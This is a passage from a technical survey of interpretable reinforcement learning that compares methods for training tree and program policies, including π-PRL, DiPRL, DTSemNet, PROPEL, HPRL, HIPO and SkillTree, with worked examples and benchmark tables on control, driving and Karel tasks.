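Making a soft program hard means hardening its structure as well as its tests. π-PRL, a method published by Qiu and Zhu in 2022, uses reward to train programs written in a very small language. A program is either an action or a statement of the form "if this condition holds, take this action; otherwise, run another program". Each condition compares a weighted sum of the state variables with zero. Every program is therefore a chain of tests, and Hu and colleagues limit its depth to 6 in their experiments.

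During training, π-PRL keeps chains of every depth at once and gives depth d a probability p_d. The policy blends them:

π(a | s) = Σ_d p_d π_d(a | s).

π-PRL first trains a mixture of experts whose gate ignores the state. Each expert is a chain that uses sigmoids in place of yes/no conditions. When this stage ends, π-PRL keeps the most probable chain, deletes the others, replaces the sigmoids with hard thresholds and continues training the remaining program.

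If three chains have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, keeping only the most probable one removes 60 per cent of the blend. Hu and colleagues, who call each complete chain a program path, analyse how this affects the return.

1. A standard identity compares any two policies. The change in return is the average, over the states that the new policy visits, of how much better or worse its actions are according to the old policy's action values Q, multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − γ). The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight.
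2. The blend is a weighted sum, so deleting paths transfers their total probability m to the path that remains. Let Q_del and Q_keep be the average values of the actions that the deleted and kept paths would choose. Then

   change in return = average of m(Q_keep − Q_del) ÷ (1 − γ).

3. The return therefore falls if the deleted paths are better than the kept one, and the size of the fall depends on both m and the difference in value. If the kept path is better, deletion raises the return.
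4. The entropy H = −Σ_d p_d log p_d measures how widely the probability is spread. It is zero when one path has all of it. Entropy is never smaller than −log of the largest probability, so m ≤ 1 − e⁻ᴴ ≤ H.
5. If the difference in value is never more than Δ in either direction, the return changes by at most ΔH ÷ (1 − γ).

In the example with three chains, m is 0.6. If the deleted chains' actions are worth 2 units more on average and γ is 0.99, the return falls by 0.6 × 2 × 100 = 120. The entropy is 1.08, which limits m to at most 0.66, close to the true value of 0.6.

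Hu and colleagues' method, DiPRL, uses this result by adding an entropy penalty to π-PRL's training. The penalty grows stronger while the entropy is above a small target and weaker once it is below. By the end of training, one chain has nearly all the probability, so extracting that chain deletes very little.

The point at which training settles on a structure affects performance. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.001, extracting the program reduced the average DoorKey return from 0.94 to 0.70. A coefficient of 0.5 almost eliminated this drop but gave poor results on LunarLander, probably because training settled on a structure too early. The self-adjusting penalty gave a return of 0.95 on DoorKey before and after extraction.

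The target entropy is a similar compromise, and DiPRL sets it to a tenth of the maximum. A target of zero lowered the DoorKey return to 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.43, which suggests that some runs solved the task and others failed. A target equal to the maximum, which puts no pressure on the model to reduce entropy, gave a return of 0.19.

### Thresholds that the bound leaves out

Extraction also replaces the sigmoids in the kept chain with hard thresholds, the change that turned the smooth tanh controller into a switch. The analysis assumes that the chain behaves the same way before and after extraction, and the entropy of the program's structure does not measure the error this replacement causes.

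The error can be large, as in HalfCheetah Hurdle, where a running robot has to clear obstacles. Before extraction, π-PRL's entropy on this task was already down to 0.4 per cent of its maximum, so extraction deleted at most about 0.7 per cent of the blend. The average return still fell from 250 to −849. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to the hard thresholds, and little else could explain it.

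DiPRL has no penalty that makes its tests steeper, so its theory doesn't explain why it avoids the same collapse. One possibility is that training for longer on nearly a single program lets the weights grow, which has the same effect as raising α. Measuring how steep both methods' tests are just before extraction could confirm or rule this out.

### What hardening cost π-PRL

The table shows results for π-PRL at each stage, alongside those for DiPRL and a network trained with PPO. None of the programs was trained from a teacher. Each figure is an average over three training runs. In Ant CrossMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, and Pusher2D is a manipulation task.

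| Task | π-PRL, soft | π-PRL, hardened | π-PRL, fine-tuned | DiPRL | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 | −780 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 | −657 |
| Pusher2D | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 | −87 |
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MountainCar | −173 | −179 | −172 | −111 | −99 |

Fine-tuning recovered the performance lost to hardening on Pusher2D and DoorKey, but only about a third of it on HalfCheetah Hurdle and Ant CrossMaze, even though it used half of the training budget. On Ant RandomGoal, a third task with continuous commands, hardening increased the robot's average distance to its goal from 1.84 to 3.05. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 2.35, compared with 0.99 for DiPRL.

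The size of the drop on HalfCheetah Hurdle is very uncertain, because there were only three runs and π-PRL's standard deviation was 479 before hardening, 627 after it and 916 after fine-tuning. The 870-point drop on Ant CrossMaze is clearer, because the standard deviations were 180 and 105.

DiPRL's advantage is not due only to the entropy penalty. On the two tasks with the largest drops, π-PRL stops training its soft program halfway through the training budget, while DiPRL trains its own throughout. This may partly explain why DiPRL beats even the soft version of π-PRL on HalfCheetah Hurdle. On Ant CrossMaze, DiPRL's return is 143 points lower than the soft version's, so the penalty may have prevented the collapse but made the program less capable.

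Extraction also tends to leave π-PRL with shorter programs. On MountainCar, its final programs had an average depth of 1.3, compared with 3.7 for DiPRL. Short programs alone can't explain the poor return, though, because Engelhardt and colleagues solved MountainCar with a single oblique test.

On LunarLander, the methods hardly differ. DiPRL achieved a return of 260, and π-PRL achieved 240 after hardening and 257 after fine-tuning. In the same experiments, DiPRL closed 81 per cent of the gap between the VIPER tree and the network on LunarLander and 95 per cent on DoorKey, although it was trained on reward, not to imitate the network.

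### Cooling a tree until it can be frozen

The most direct remedy is to make the tests steeper during training, until hardening changes almost nothing. Moayyedi and Yang describe this as lowering a temperature T = 1 ÷ α and call the hardened result a frozen tree. Freezing keeps every weight in every test, so the frozen tree is oblique, but each leaf keeps only its most likely label.

They measured the effect of freezing on their artificial classification problem with four classes.

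| Steepness α during training | Accuracy, soft tree | Accuracy, frozen tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 100 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Raised from 0.01 to 100 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Raised from 1 to 100 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

A tree that loses little accuracy when frozen can still be worse than one that loses more. The tree trained at α = 100 lost only 1.5 points, but the one trained at α = 1 was still more accurate after losing more than 7. Gradually raising α from 1 gave the best accuracy both before and after freezing. Training that began at α = 0.01 lost almost nothing on freezing but ended 11 points lower.

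The soft tree for the bridge-maintenance task had 1,023 tests. A penalty on weight size during training pushed many of the weights towards zero. After freezing the tree, Moayyedi and Yang simplified it in three ways. They removed tests whose weights were all close to zero, since the result of such a test doesn't depend on the state. They used linear programming to find and delete branches that no state can reach, such as one that requires x₁ + x₂ to be both below 0 and above 5. Finally, they merged neighbouring leaves that held the same action.

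One test survived. With s₁ as the share of girders in good condition and s₂ as the share in fair condition, the policy is to repair the bridge if

5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0,

and otherwise to carry out maintenance. In practice, this means repairing when less than about 70 per cent of the girders are in good condition. The average cost was 1,594, compared with 1,577 for the soft tree, and a difference this small could be chance. The result shows that freezing can be almost free when a task has a very simple solution, and the drop on HalfCheetah Hurdle is a warning against expecting the same on harder ones.

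### Running a hard tree and borrowing a soft gradient

In another approach, the tree makes hard decisions throughout training, and the learning algorithm updates it using the gradient of a soft version. Researchers call this a straight-through gradient.

Paleja and colleagues use it to train interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs), which first appeared in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022). An ICCT has axis-aligned tests, and each leaf has a linear formula that can use all the state variables or only a few. ICCTs learn from reward through SAC.

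Their worked example uses the test 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0 and the state (2, 3).

1. A softmax converts the sizes of the weights, 2 and 1, into shares of 0.73 and 0.27.
2. The tree rounds these shares to 1 and 0, so the test uses only x₁ and becomes 2x₁ − 1 > 0.
3. For this state, 2x₁ − 1 is 3, which a sigmoid would convert into a probability of 0.95.
4. The tree rounds this to 1 and follows the "true" branch.

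The trick is in how the program computes each rounded number. It uses the expression

hard + soft − copy of soft,

and tells the software to treat the copy as a constant. The two soft terms cancel, so the value is the hard one, but the gradient comes from the soft term. The weight on x₂ therefore keeps receiving updates even though the test currently ignores x₂. If x₂ would be more useful, its weight can grow until it overtakes the other, and the test changes variable.

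SYMPOL applies the same kind of gradient to ordinary trees with constant leaves, and trains them with PPO. Each test has a score and a threshold for every variable, and uses the variable with the highest score. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) recommends training trees this way because gradient descent can adjust all the tests together, as in a soft tree.

Training becomes unstable whenever a test near the top of the tree changes. To compensate, SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times as much as at the start.

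SYMPOL's trees averaged only 50 nodes after pruning, compared with 292 for the depth-8 trees distilled from a network. On Pendulum, SYMPOL's hard tree had a return of −323, close to the soft tree's −310, while the distilled hard tree scored −854. Good hard trees therefore exist for this task, and most of the distilled tree's loss came from how the researchers obtained it rather than from its inability to blend constant commands.

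Straight-through training updates the tree that acts using the gradient of a different function, so a step that looks like an improvement may not be one. Panda and colleagues demonstrate this with a tree in which every parameter was correct except the two weights of the top test. Training with a straight-through gradient stopped at the wrong weights, while their own method moved steadily towards the right ones.

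### An exact network for an oblique tree

DTSemNet, a method by Panda and colleagues, avoids the mismatch by building a network that makes exactly the same choices as a hard oblique tree. The network computes the weighted sum zᵢ for each test and then scores each leaf. A test adds nothing to a leaf's score if it is on the path to that leaf and sends the state down the other branch. Otherwise it adds |zᵢ|.

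The state passes every test on the path to only one leaf. That leaf receives the full total and every other leaf loses at least one term, so the highest-scoring leaf is always the one the tree would reach. For the depth-2 tree from the discussion of soft trees, the weighted sums were 0.5 at the root, 1 at the left test and −1 at the right test, and a positive sum means "go right".

| Leaf | From the root | From the left test | From the right test | Score |
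|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Left, right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Right, left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Right, right | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The tree goes right at the root and then left, reaching the leaf with the highest score. Each action's score is the highest score among its leaves. The network needs only weighted sums and units that output zero for negative inputs, so ordinary gradient descent can train it.

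The guarantee covers only the action with the highest score. During training, PPO converts the scores into probabilities and samples from them, as it does with any network. Here the two actions have scores of 2.5 and 2.0, so PPO would choose the tree's action only 62 per cent of the time. The finished controller always takes the highest-scoring action, so it still behaves somewhat differently from the policy PPO was improving. But the tree's tests and leaves don't change, and a neural policy also switches from sampling to taking the highest-scoring action when it stops exploring.

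Continuous commands are harder because the controller must use the linear formula of a single leaf, and selecting one leaf provides no gradient for training the tests. Panda and colleagues therefore begin each round of training by blending the four highest-scoring leaves, and later reduce the number to one. For example, if two leaves scored 2.5 and 2.0 and the temperature were 0.5, their blending weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. Once the number of leaves used for each command reaches one, the tests stay fixed and training adjusts the leaves' formulas to suit hard decisions.

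They describe this procedure as free of approximation because the gradient at each stage is that of the function the model computes. The blended model is still a different policy from the final tree, and it gives the next stage a good starting point.

An experiment on a data set of medical scans suggests why the blend helps. A straight-through gradient updates only the selected leaf's formula, so the other leaves never become good enough to receive any data. With this gradient, only 8 leaves handled more than 180 examples each at the end of training, compared with 20 when training blended four leaves. Blending also lowered the prediction error from 1.45 to 1.09.

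The evaluation on control tasks uses five training runs per method and networks with about as many parameters as the trees. The StarCraft II task has 32 inputs and 30 actions.

| Task | DTSemNet | Network | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 496 |
| Acrobot | −82.5 | −84 | −88.6 |
| LunarLander | 252.5 | 245 | −85 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 15.5 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| LunarLander, continuous engines | 282 | 276 | 256 |
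| BipedalWalker | 325 | 315 | 301 |

The methods differ much less on the two continuous tasks at the bottom. On these tasks, both kinds of tree have linear formulas in their leaves, so hard tests don't reduce the command to a switch. In the one-test example, a leaf with the formula a = x would restore the smooth ramp near zero.

On BipedalWalker, DTSemNet's tree has 128 leaves, each with its own linear formula, and returned 325. Deproost and colleagues' later method used about 117 regional linear controllers on the same task and returned 226, while its teacher returned 313. DTSemNet's result shows that a similar number of linear pieces is enough for this robot, so the Voronoi students' loss must come from the shape of their regions or from the way they learned. They copied recordings, while DTSemNet trained on reward.

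### Conflicting results for DTSemNet

Panda and colleagues report that DTSemNet matches or beats small networks on every task with discrete actions. But when Hu and colleagues ran it as a baseline, it averaged −200 on MountainCar, the score of a car that never reaches the top before time runs out, and 0 on DoorKey.

The two sets of experiments share only three tasks. Their results are similar on Acrobot (−82.5 and −79) and LunarLander (252.5 and 258) but conflict on CartPole, where Panda and colleagues reported the maximum score of 500 in all five runs and Hu and colleagues reported an average of 327 over three. Panda and colleagues did not test MountainCar or DoorKey, so the failures on those tasks don't contradict their results, but they do weaken the general claim that DTSemNet can replace a network.

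Good oblique trees exist for both DoorKey and MountainCar, so the failures come from training. The rewards in both tasks give a learner little information. DoorKey gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal, and MountainCar gives the same penalty at every step until the car reaches the top. A policy that never succeeds by chance has no successful behavior to imitate or improve. CartPole and LunarLander give useful rewards from the first few steps.

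Hu and colleagues say they added a reward for distance when training on MountainCar. They ran DTSemNet with its original code, and if that code lacked this reward, that alone could explain the failure.

Settings are another likely cause, and the best explanation for CartPole. Hu and colleagues used DTSemNet's default policy settings on every task, although an engineer has to choose the tree's size by hand. DiPRL also had a self-adjusting penalty that was developed on these same tasks. In both papers, the team's own method does best.

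The difference between versions of DTSemNet probably doesn't matter here. Hu and colleagues cite the 2024 version, which used a straight-through gradient for continuous commands. That gradient may have contributed to DTSemNet's return of −4,790 on HalfCheetah Hurdle. With discrete actions, both versions use the same exact encoding.

SYMPOL's return of 0.96 on DoorKey shows that a hard tree can learn this kind of task directly from reward, although the grid sizes may have differed. A fair test of DTSemNet would tune its tree size and exploration on MountainCar and DoorKey as carefully as the settings of competing methods, and use more than three random seeds. An exact encoding removes the loss from hardening, but without such a test it is unclear whether training will find a good policy.

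## Modular and hierarchical programs

A programmatic policy is a policy written as a program in a small, fixed language. The chains of tests that π-PRL and DiPRL train are a simple example, because their language contains only conditions and actions. Richer languages add arithmetic, loops, memory of earlier steps and reusable parts.

A grammar defines a language by listing the ways to build a legal program. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) uses a grammar with three main rules for programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The programs read 29 sensors and set the acceleration and steering.

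- A program E is either a controller C or "if B then E₁ else E₂".
- A condition B tests whether a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings is above zero, or joins two conditions with "and" or "or".
- A controller C is c₁P + c₂I + c₃D, the formula for PID control (proportional, integral and derivative), which engineers have long used to hold a quantity at a target.

Verma and colleagues call this kind of grammar a sketch. It records an engineer's guess about the structure of a good controller, and a search then fills in the conditions, sensors and constants.

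### Arithmetic and earlier readings

In the PID formula, P is the current error (the target minus the latest reading), I is the sum of the last five errors, and D is the previous reading minus the latest one. One program that the search found sets the acceleration to

3.97P + 0.01I + 48.79D,

where the readings are of engine speed. The target is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise.

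Suppose the car is centred and the latest engine speed reading is 0.40. If the speed has been steady for five steps, the formula gives 0.159 + 0.002 + 0 = 0.16, and the car speeds up gently. If the last five readings were 0.36, 0.37, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40, the engine is already gaining speed, and the formula gives 0.159 + 0.003 − 0.488 = −0.33. A tree that tests only the latest readings has to give the same command in both cases.

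If earlier readings count as state variables, each program in this language is an oblique tree with a linear formula in each leaf. The sketch helps mainly by ruling out most such trees. An unrestricted linear formula over five readings from each of 29 sensors has 145 weights and a constant, while a PID controller has three coefficients, a target and a choice of sensor.

Other languages also allow loops, such as "while the way ahead is clear, move" in programs for Karel, a robot in a grid world. A Karel program runs once from start to finish, so its current position in the code is a form of memory. Hierarchical programs can also call the same part from many places, whereas a tree needs a separate copy of a behaviour in every branch that uses it.

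### Leaving a tight parking space

A tree without memory always gives the same command for the same observation. This is a serious limitation in a task from *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020), where a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. If the space is tight, the car must go forwards and backwards several times.

Their policy is a state machine that stores a current mode. Each mode has its own command, and the policy changes mode when the observation meets certain conditions.

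| Mode | Speed and steering angle | Change of mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 and 0.35 (forwards, left) | To mode 2 when the front gap is at most 0.31; to mode 3 when the car has moved far enough sideways |
| 2 | −2.0 and −0.09 (backwards, right) | To mode 1 when the rear gap is at most 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.6 and −0.35 (forwards, right) | Stop when the car is parallel to the lane |

Suppose the car has a gap of 0.8 both in front and behind. It should keep going forwards in mode 1 and backwards in mode 2, but a tree that tests only the two gaps picks the same direction in both modes. If the tree reverses when the front gap is at most 0.31 and otherwise goes forwards, then once the front gap shrinks to 0.31, the car reverses for one step, the gap grows to perhaps 0.4, and the car drives forwards again. It moves back and forth beside the front car and never makes enough room to swing out.

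The difficulty depends on what the tree can observe. The car moves slightly sideways on each pass, so its exact position and angle usually differ between the forward and backward passes. A policy that observes the full state does not need memory to be optimal, but its decision boundaries would have to combine position, angle and the width of the space, and a small tree may not be able to represent them.

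A simpler fix is to add the car's last command to the observation. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that a decision tree could then represent the repeated manoeuvre. For example, if the last command was "backwards", the tree continues backwards until the rear gap is 0.33. This works because each mode has a different command, so the last command identifies the mode. If two modes shared a command, the task would need a separate stored variable.

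Inala and colleagues train the state machine to imitate a trajectory optimiser rather than a neural network. The optimiser uses a model of the car.

1. For each starting position, the optimiser finds a fixed sequence of commands and durations that gets the car out.
2. The student groups the segments of these sequences into modes, then fits a command to each mode and a condition to each change of mode.
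3. The optimiser runs again with a modified goal. It maximises the reward plus a term that is larger when the current student would be likely to produce the same sequence. The teacher therefore moves towards solutions that the student can copy.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

A reward of zero means the car reached its goal without a collision. In an example with two starting positions, the student's rewards rose from −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round to −0.15 and −0.04 after the second.

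A good state machine should handle a tighter parking space by repeating modes 1 and 2 more often. Inala and colleagues report that their machines generalise this way, with at most four modes on every task. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 deep Q-networks on gaps of 12.0 to 13.5 between the parked cars and tested them on gaps of 11.0 to 12.0.

| Model | Success in training | Success on tighter gaps | Runs that solved all 100 tighter cases |
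|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 26% | 16% | 2 of 30 |
| Network | 86% | 18% | 0 of 15 |

The two successful machines show that the model class contains a policy that generalises, but the training method rarely found one. An engineer could train many machines and keep the best, provided some of the tighter cases are available for testing.

### Searching for a program near a neural teacher

Programs are hard to train directly because a small change to the code can greatly change the return. Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), a method by Verma and colleagues, uses a neural teacher to guide the search.

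1. DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous commands, trains a network to drive. The network completes a lap while NDPS records the sensor readings and commands.
2. NDPS lists program templates that the sketch allows, shortest first, and tunes their constants to match the network's commands. It test-drives the closest matches and keeps the one with the highest reward.
3. The program drives a lap, and the network labels the new situations, as in DAgger.
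4. NDPS lists programs with a similar structure to the current one, tunes their constants and picks the program whose commands are closest to the network's.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops improving.

The table gives the average lap time in seconds and the average reward per time step on two tracks. The search had a limit of 12 hours.

| Controller | CG-Speedway-1, lap | Reward | Aalborg, lap | Reward |
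|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 54.3 | 118.4 | 109.7 | 71.2 |
| NDPS | 61.6 | 115.3 | 158.9 | 54.9 |
| NDPS without conditions | 61.6 | 115.3 | 165.1 | 52.8 |
| Search without a teacher | 127.1 | 58.7 | No lap completed | – |

The program achieves 97 per cent of the teacher's reward on the easier track and 77 per cent on Aalborg, which has harder turns. The teacher matters a great deal, as do the sketch and the relabelled data from step 3. When either of those two was removed, the search found no program that could complete a lap on either track.

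On CG-Speedway-1 and Aalborg, most of the program's return comes from the PID formula rather than from switching between controllers. Removing every "if" slows each lap by less than a tenth of a second on CG-Speedway-1 and by about six seconds on Aalborg. The acceleration program above may show why. Its two branches differ only in their target, and one applies only within 0.001 of the centre line, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the car will use the other branch nearly all the time.

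### Alternating between a network and a program

A fixed teacher may drive in a way that no program in the sketch can copy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with PROPEL, which repeatedly uses a network to improve a program.

1. PROPEL starts with a program π.
2. It freezes the program and trains a network f on reward, so that the combined command π(s) + λf(s) earns more. A small λ keeps the combination close to the program.
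3. It uses the combination as a teacher and fits a new program to it with a DAgger loop. This step is called projection.
4. It discards the network and repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new program.

Verma and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the programs' average shortfall from the best program is at most of the order of

σ√(1/T + ε) + β,

where σ measures the noise in the estimated gradient, ε the imitation error in each projection and β the bias in the gradient. More rounds shrink only the 1/T term. If ε is 0.01, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 lowers the square root from 0.141 to 0.100, and further rounds hardly help. On the other hand, imitation errors do not build up from one round to the next. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is unlikely to hold for a racing car, so the result supports the design but doesn't guarantee its performance.

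The driving experiments used 25 training runs per method. Each cell gives the median lap time in seconds, followed by the share of runs that crashed. No median is available when more than half the runs crashed.

| Controller | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (DDPG) | 78.8, 24% | 89.7, 28% | 101.1, 40% | –, 68% | –, 92% |
| NDPS program | 108.3, 24% | 126.8, 28% | 163.3, 40% | –, 68% | –, 92% |
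| VIPER tree | 83.6, 24% | 87.5, 28% | 110.6, 40% | –, 68% | –, 92% |
| PROPEL program | 93.7, 4% | 119.2, 4% | 147.3, 12% | 124.6, 16% | 256.6, 16% |
| PROPEL tree | 78.3, 4% | 79.4, 4% | 109.8, 16% | 118.8, 24% | 236.0, 36% |

These results are evidence against using programs to recover the return that a single tree loses. VIPER's trees come within ten seconds of the network on Aalborg, while the NDPS programs are more than a minute slower. PROPEL also gets faster laps from trees than from programs on every track. The PID sketch is evidently too restrictive for fast driving.

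The students that imitated a fixed network have exactly the same crash rates as the network, which suggests that a failed teacher always produced a failed student. PROPEL crashes much less often, but it started from a hand-written PID controller that took 313 seconds per lap on G-Track and never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a DDPG network instead, it failed on multiple tracks. The lower crash rate is therefore partly due to the hand-written controller.

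### Programs on unfamiliar tracks

Programs do better than neural networks on tracks they were not trained on. Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL's programs and the networks on 20 combinations of training and test track. The programs typically completed a lap on ten and the networks on two, with PROPEL's trees in between. The earlier NDPS programs completed all four of their unfamiliar tracks, while the networks crashed on every one.

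Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs transferred well because they drove slowly. They tested this by changing the networks' reward to

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1. With β = 0.5, speed along the track earns half as much, and networks learn to drive more cautiously.

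Only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete a lap of CG-Speedway-1, but about three-quarters of those 13 also completed one unfamiliar track, and 69 per cent completed another. On Aalborg, 4 of 15 learned to complete a lap, and all four transferred to both test tracks. Networks can therefore transfer well, and the earlier comparison exaggerated the advantage of programs.

Speed is only part of the explanation. The NDPS programs were faster than the cautious networks on CG-Speedway-1, at about 61 seconds per lap compared with 77, yet all three programs transferred to both test tracks. Another likely reason is that the published program uses only two of the 29 sensors for acceleration, so it can't learn to rely on accidental features of the training track. Rajabpour and colleagues found that giving networks fewer inputs helped them generalise in Karel.

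### Improving a program by small edits

NDPS and PROPEL depend on a sketch designed for driving. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a more general search. It starts with a short program, replaces one part at a time with every small expression of the right type, and keeps the version closest to the teacher. Typing rules out errors such as adding a number to a true/false value. The replacement may contain the old part, so the program can grow over many rounds even though each edit is small. A DAgger loop supplies new states between rounds.

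The teacher was a neural network that swings a pendulum upright and balances it. After four rounds, the search found a program that could do the same:

x₁ × cos(exp(sign(x₃ + exp(x₂)² − 1))).

This is short but hard to read. The sign function returns 1 or −1, so the cosine can take only two values, −0.91 and 0.93. The paper lists the inputs as the sine of the angle, its cosine and the angular velocity, but the program makes sense only if x₁ is the cosine and x₂ the sine, which also fits the paper's own hand-written controller. With θ as the angle from upright and v as the angular velocity, the torque is then

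−0.91 cos θ if v + exp(2 sin θ) > 1, and 0.93 cos θ otherwise.

Near the top, the condition is roughly v + 2θ > 0, so the program pushes against the pendulum's lean or motion. Near the bottom, where the cosine is negative, it pushes mostly in the direction of motion, which builds up the swing.

By round 56, the program had grown to 121 symbols. It imitated the network more closely but earned only slightly more reward. The paper reports that the programs perform almost as well as the teacher, but the task has only two variables, and Engelhardt and colleagues showed that a hard oblique tree of depth 5 can also solve it.

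### Choosing among programs in Karel

Many Karel tasks are too long for a search to find a single program that solves them. Hierarchical methods use several short programs and a separate policy that chooses which one runs next.

*Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (HPRL; Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) generates a million random programs of up to 40 symbols and trains a pair of networks to convert a program into 64 numbers and back. Programs with similar behaviour get similar numbers. A neural meta-policy then observes the grid and outputs 64 numbers, which the decoder network turns into a program that the robot runs for up to 100 actions. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, with the meta-policy observing the new grid each time. The meta-policy trains on reward and has no teacher. Each program receives its own reward, which shows which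 choices helped.

*Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (HIPO; Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) chooses its programs before training the policy that selects among them. It searches the same kind of 64-number space for a small set of programs, or options, that are useful, different from one another and able to work in sequence. The search multiplies each candidate's score by a factor that depends on its similarity to the options already in the set, which leaves 27 per cent of the score for a candidate with an identical code and 50 per cent for an unrelated one. It also runs each candidate in random sequences with the earlier options, so a program scores badly if it leaves the robot stuck. A neural high-level policy then trains on reward, again without a teacher, to pick the next option based on the current grid and the option that has just finished. An earlier version of the idea, *Program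 Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023), used programs as the modes of a state machine.

All the returns in the table are out of 1. LEAPS, a forerunner of both methods, searches for a single program.

| Task | Network | VIPER tree | LEAPS | HPRL | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
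| FourCorner | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.48 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| OneStroke | 0.89 | – | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Seeder | 0.96 | – | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Snake | 0.67 | – | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

On the three tasks where the network clearly beats the tree, HPRL and HIPO close the whole gap. StairClimber shows why memory helps. In an example from Rajabpour and colleagues, the robot sees the same neighbouring cells whether it is going up or down the stairs, so a tree limited to that view can't continue in the right direction.

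The network is a weak benchmark, though. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network on the same limited view plus the robot's last action. After training on grids no larger than 12 by 12 cells, it scored 1.00 on StairClimber, Maze, TopOff and FourCorner, even on 100 by 100 grids. On Harvester it scored only 0.59. Most of the apparent advantage of programs on the easier tasks therefore comes from a suitable observation and one step of memory. A tree with the same inputs might do much better than the VIPER trees in the table, but they didn't test one.

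The network beats all the programmatic methods on OneStroke and Snake. In OneStroke the robot must cover the grid without visiting a cell twice, and in Snake it must avoid a growing obstacle. Both tasks require information about a large part of the grid, which Karel's conditions about neighbouring cells can't express.

HPRL and HIPO are also only partly readable. HPRL joins the chosen programs into one long program, but this is a record of a single episode, and the meta-policy may choose different programs on another grid. HIPO's set of options is fixed, so an engineer can read them all, but not the network that chooses between them. Lin and colleagues therefore use a separate method to extract a state machine from the trained network. Together, the state machine and the options form a fully readable policy, but the returns in the table are for the neural version.

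### A tree that chooses robot skills

*SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the opposite structure, with a readable tree at the top and a network underneath. It is applied to robot arms that must complete several household tasks in a row. In the simulated kitchen, the controller takes 60 observed variables as input, outputs nine continuous commands, and gets a reward only for completing a subtask.

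1. The method cuts recordings of past behaviour into short segments and assigns each one to the nearest of 8 or 16 codewords. A network learns to reproduce the commands from the current state and the codeword. Each codeword is now a skill, and the network stays fixed from here on.
2. A soft tree of depth 6 chooses a skill at regular intervals. It trains on reward with a version of SAC, which also keeps its choices close to those in the recordings.
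3. An ordinary axis-aligned tree with at most 64 leaves learns to imitate the soft tree from 1,000 episodes.

The final tree's teacher is therefore the soft tree. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained SPiRL, a neural policy with continuous skills, and distilled it into a single tree that outputs the arm's commands directly. The table shows the average number of subtasks completed. For the last column, SPiRL counts as the teacher.

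| Task | SPiRL | Single tree | SkillTree, soft | SkillTree, distilled | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3.08 | 2.11 | 2.90 | 3.06 | 98% |
| Kitchen, harder sequence | 2.82 | 1.16 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 82% |
| CALVIN (drawer, lights and slider) | 2.77 | 1.02 | 1.90 | 2.42 | 80% |
| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 135% |

These gains over a single tree are among the largest for any richer student, and SkillTree uses only 64 leaves, compared with nearly 1,000 for the single tree. Distillation also avoids the losses from hardening described earlier, because the new tree learns from the soft tree's choices instead of keeping only the largest weight in each test. Training only on the more successful episodes raised the CALVIN score further, from 2.42 to 3.00.

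But the comparison with the single tree is uneven, because the single tree has to produce every command itself, while SkillTree leaves this to a network. A fairer test of the top level replaces SkillTree's tree with a neural policy that chooses among the same kind of discrete skills. That version completed 2.97, 2.04, 2.10 and 1.69 subtasks on the four tasks, which is no better overall than SkillTree with its tree. Choosing a skill is evidently simple enough for a small tree, and the hard part is in the skills. In the kitchen, a tree of depth 3 was enough to complete 3.03 subtasks on average.

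### Whether a hierarchy only moves the opacity

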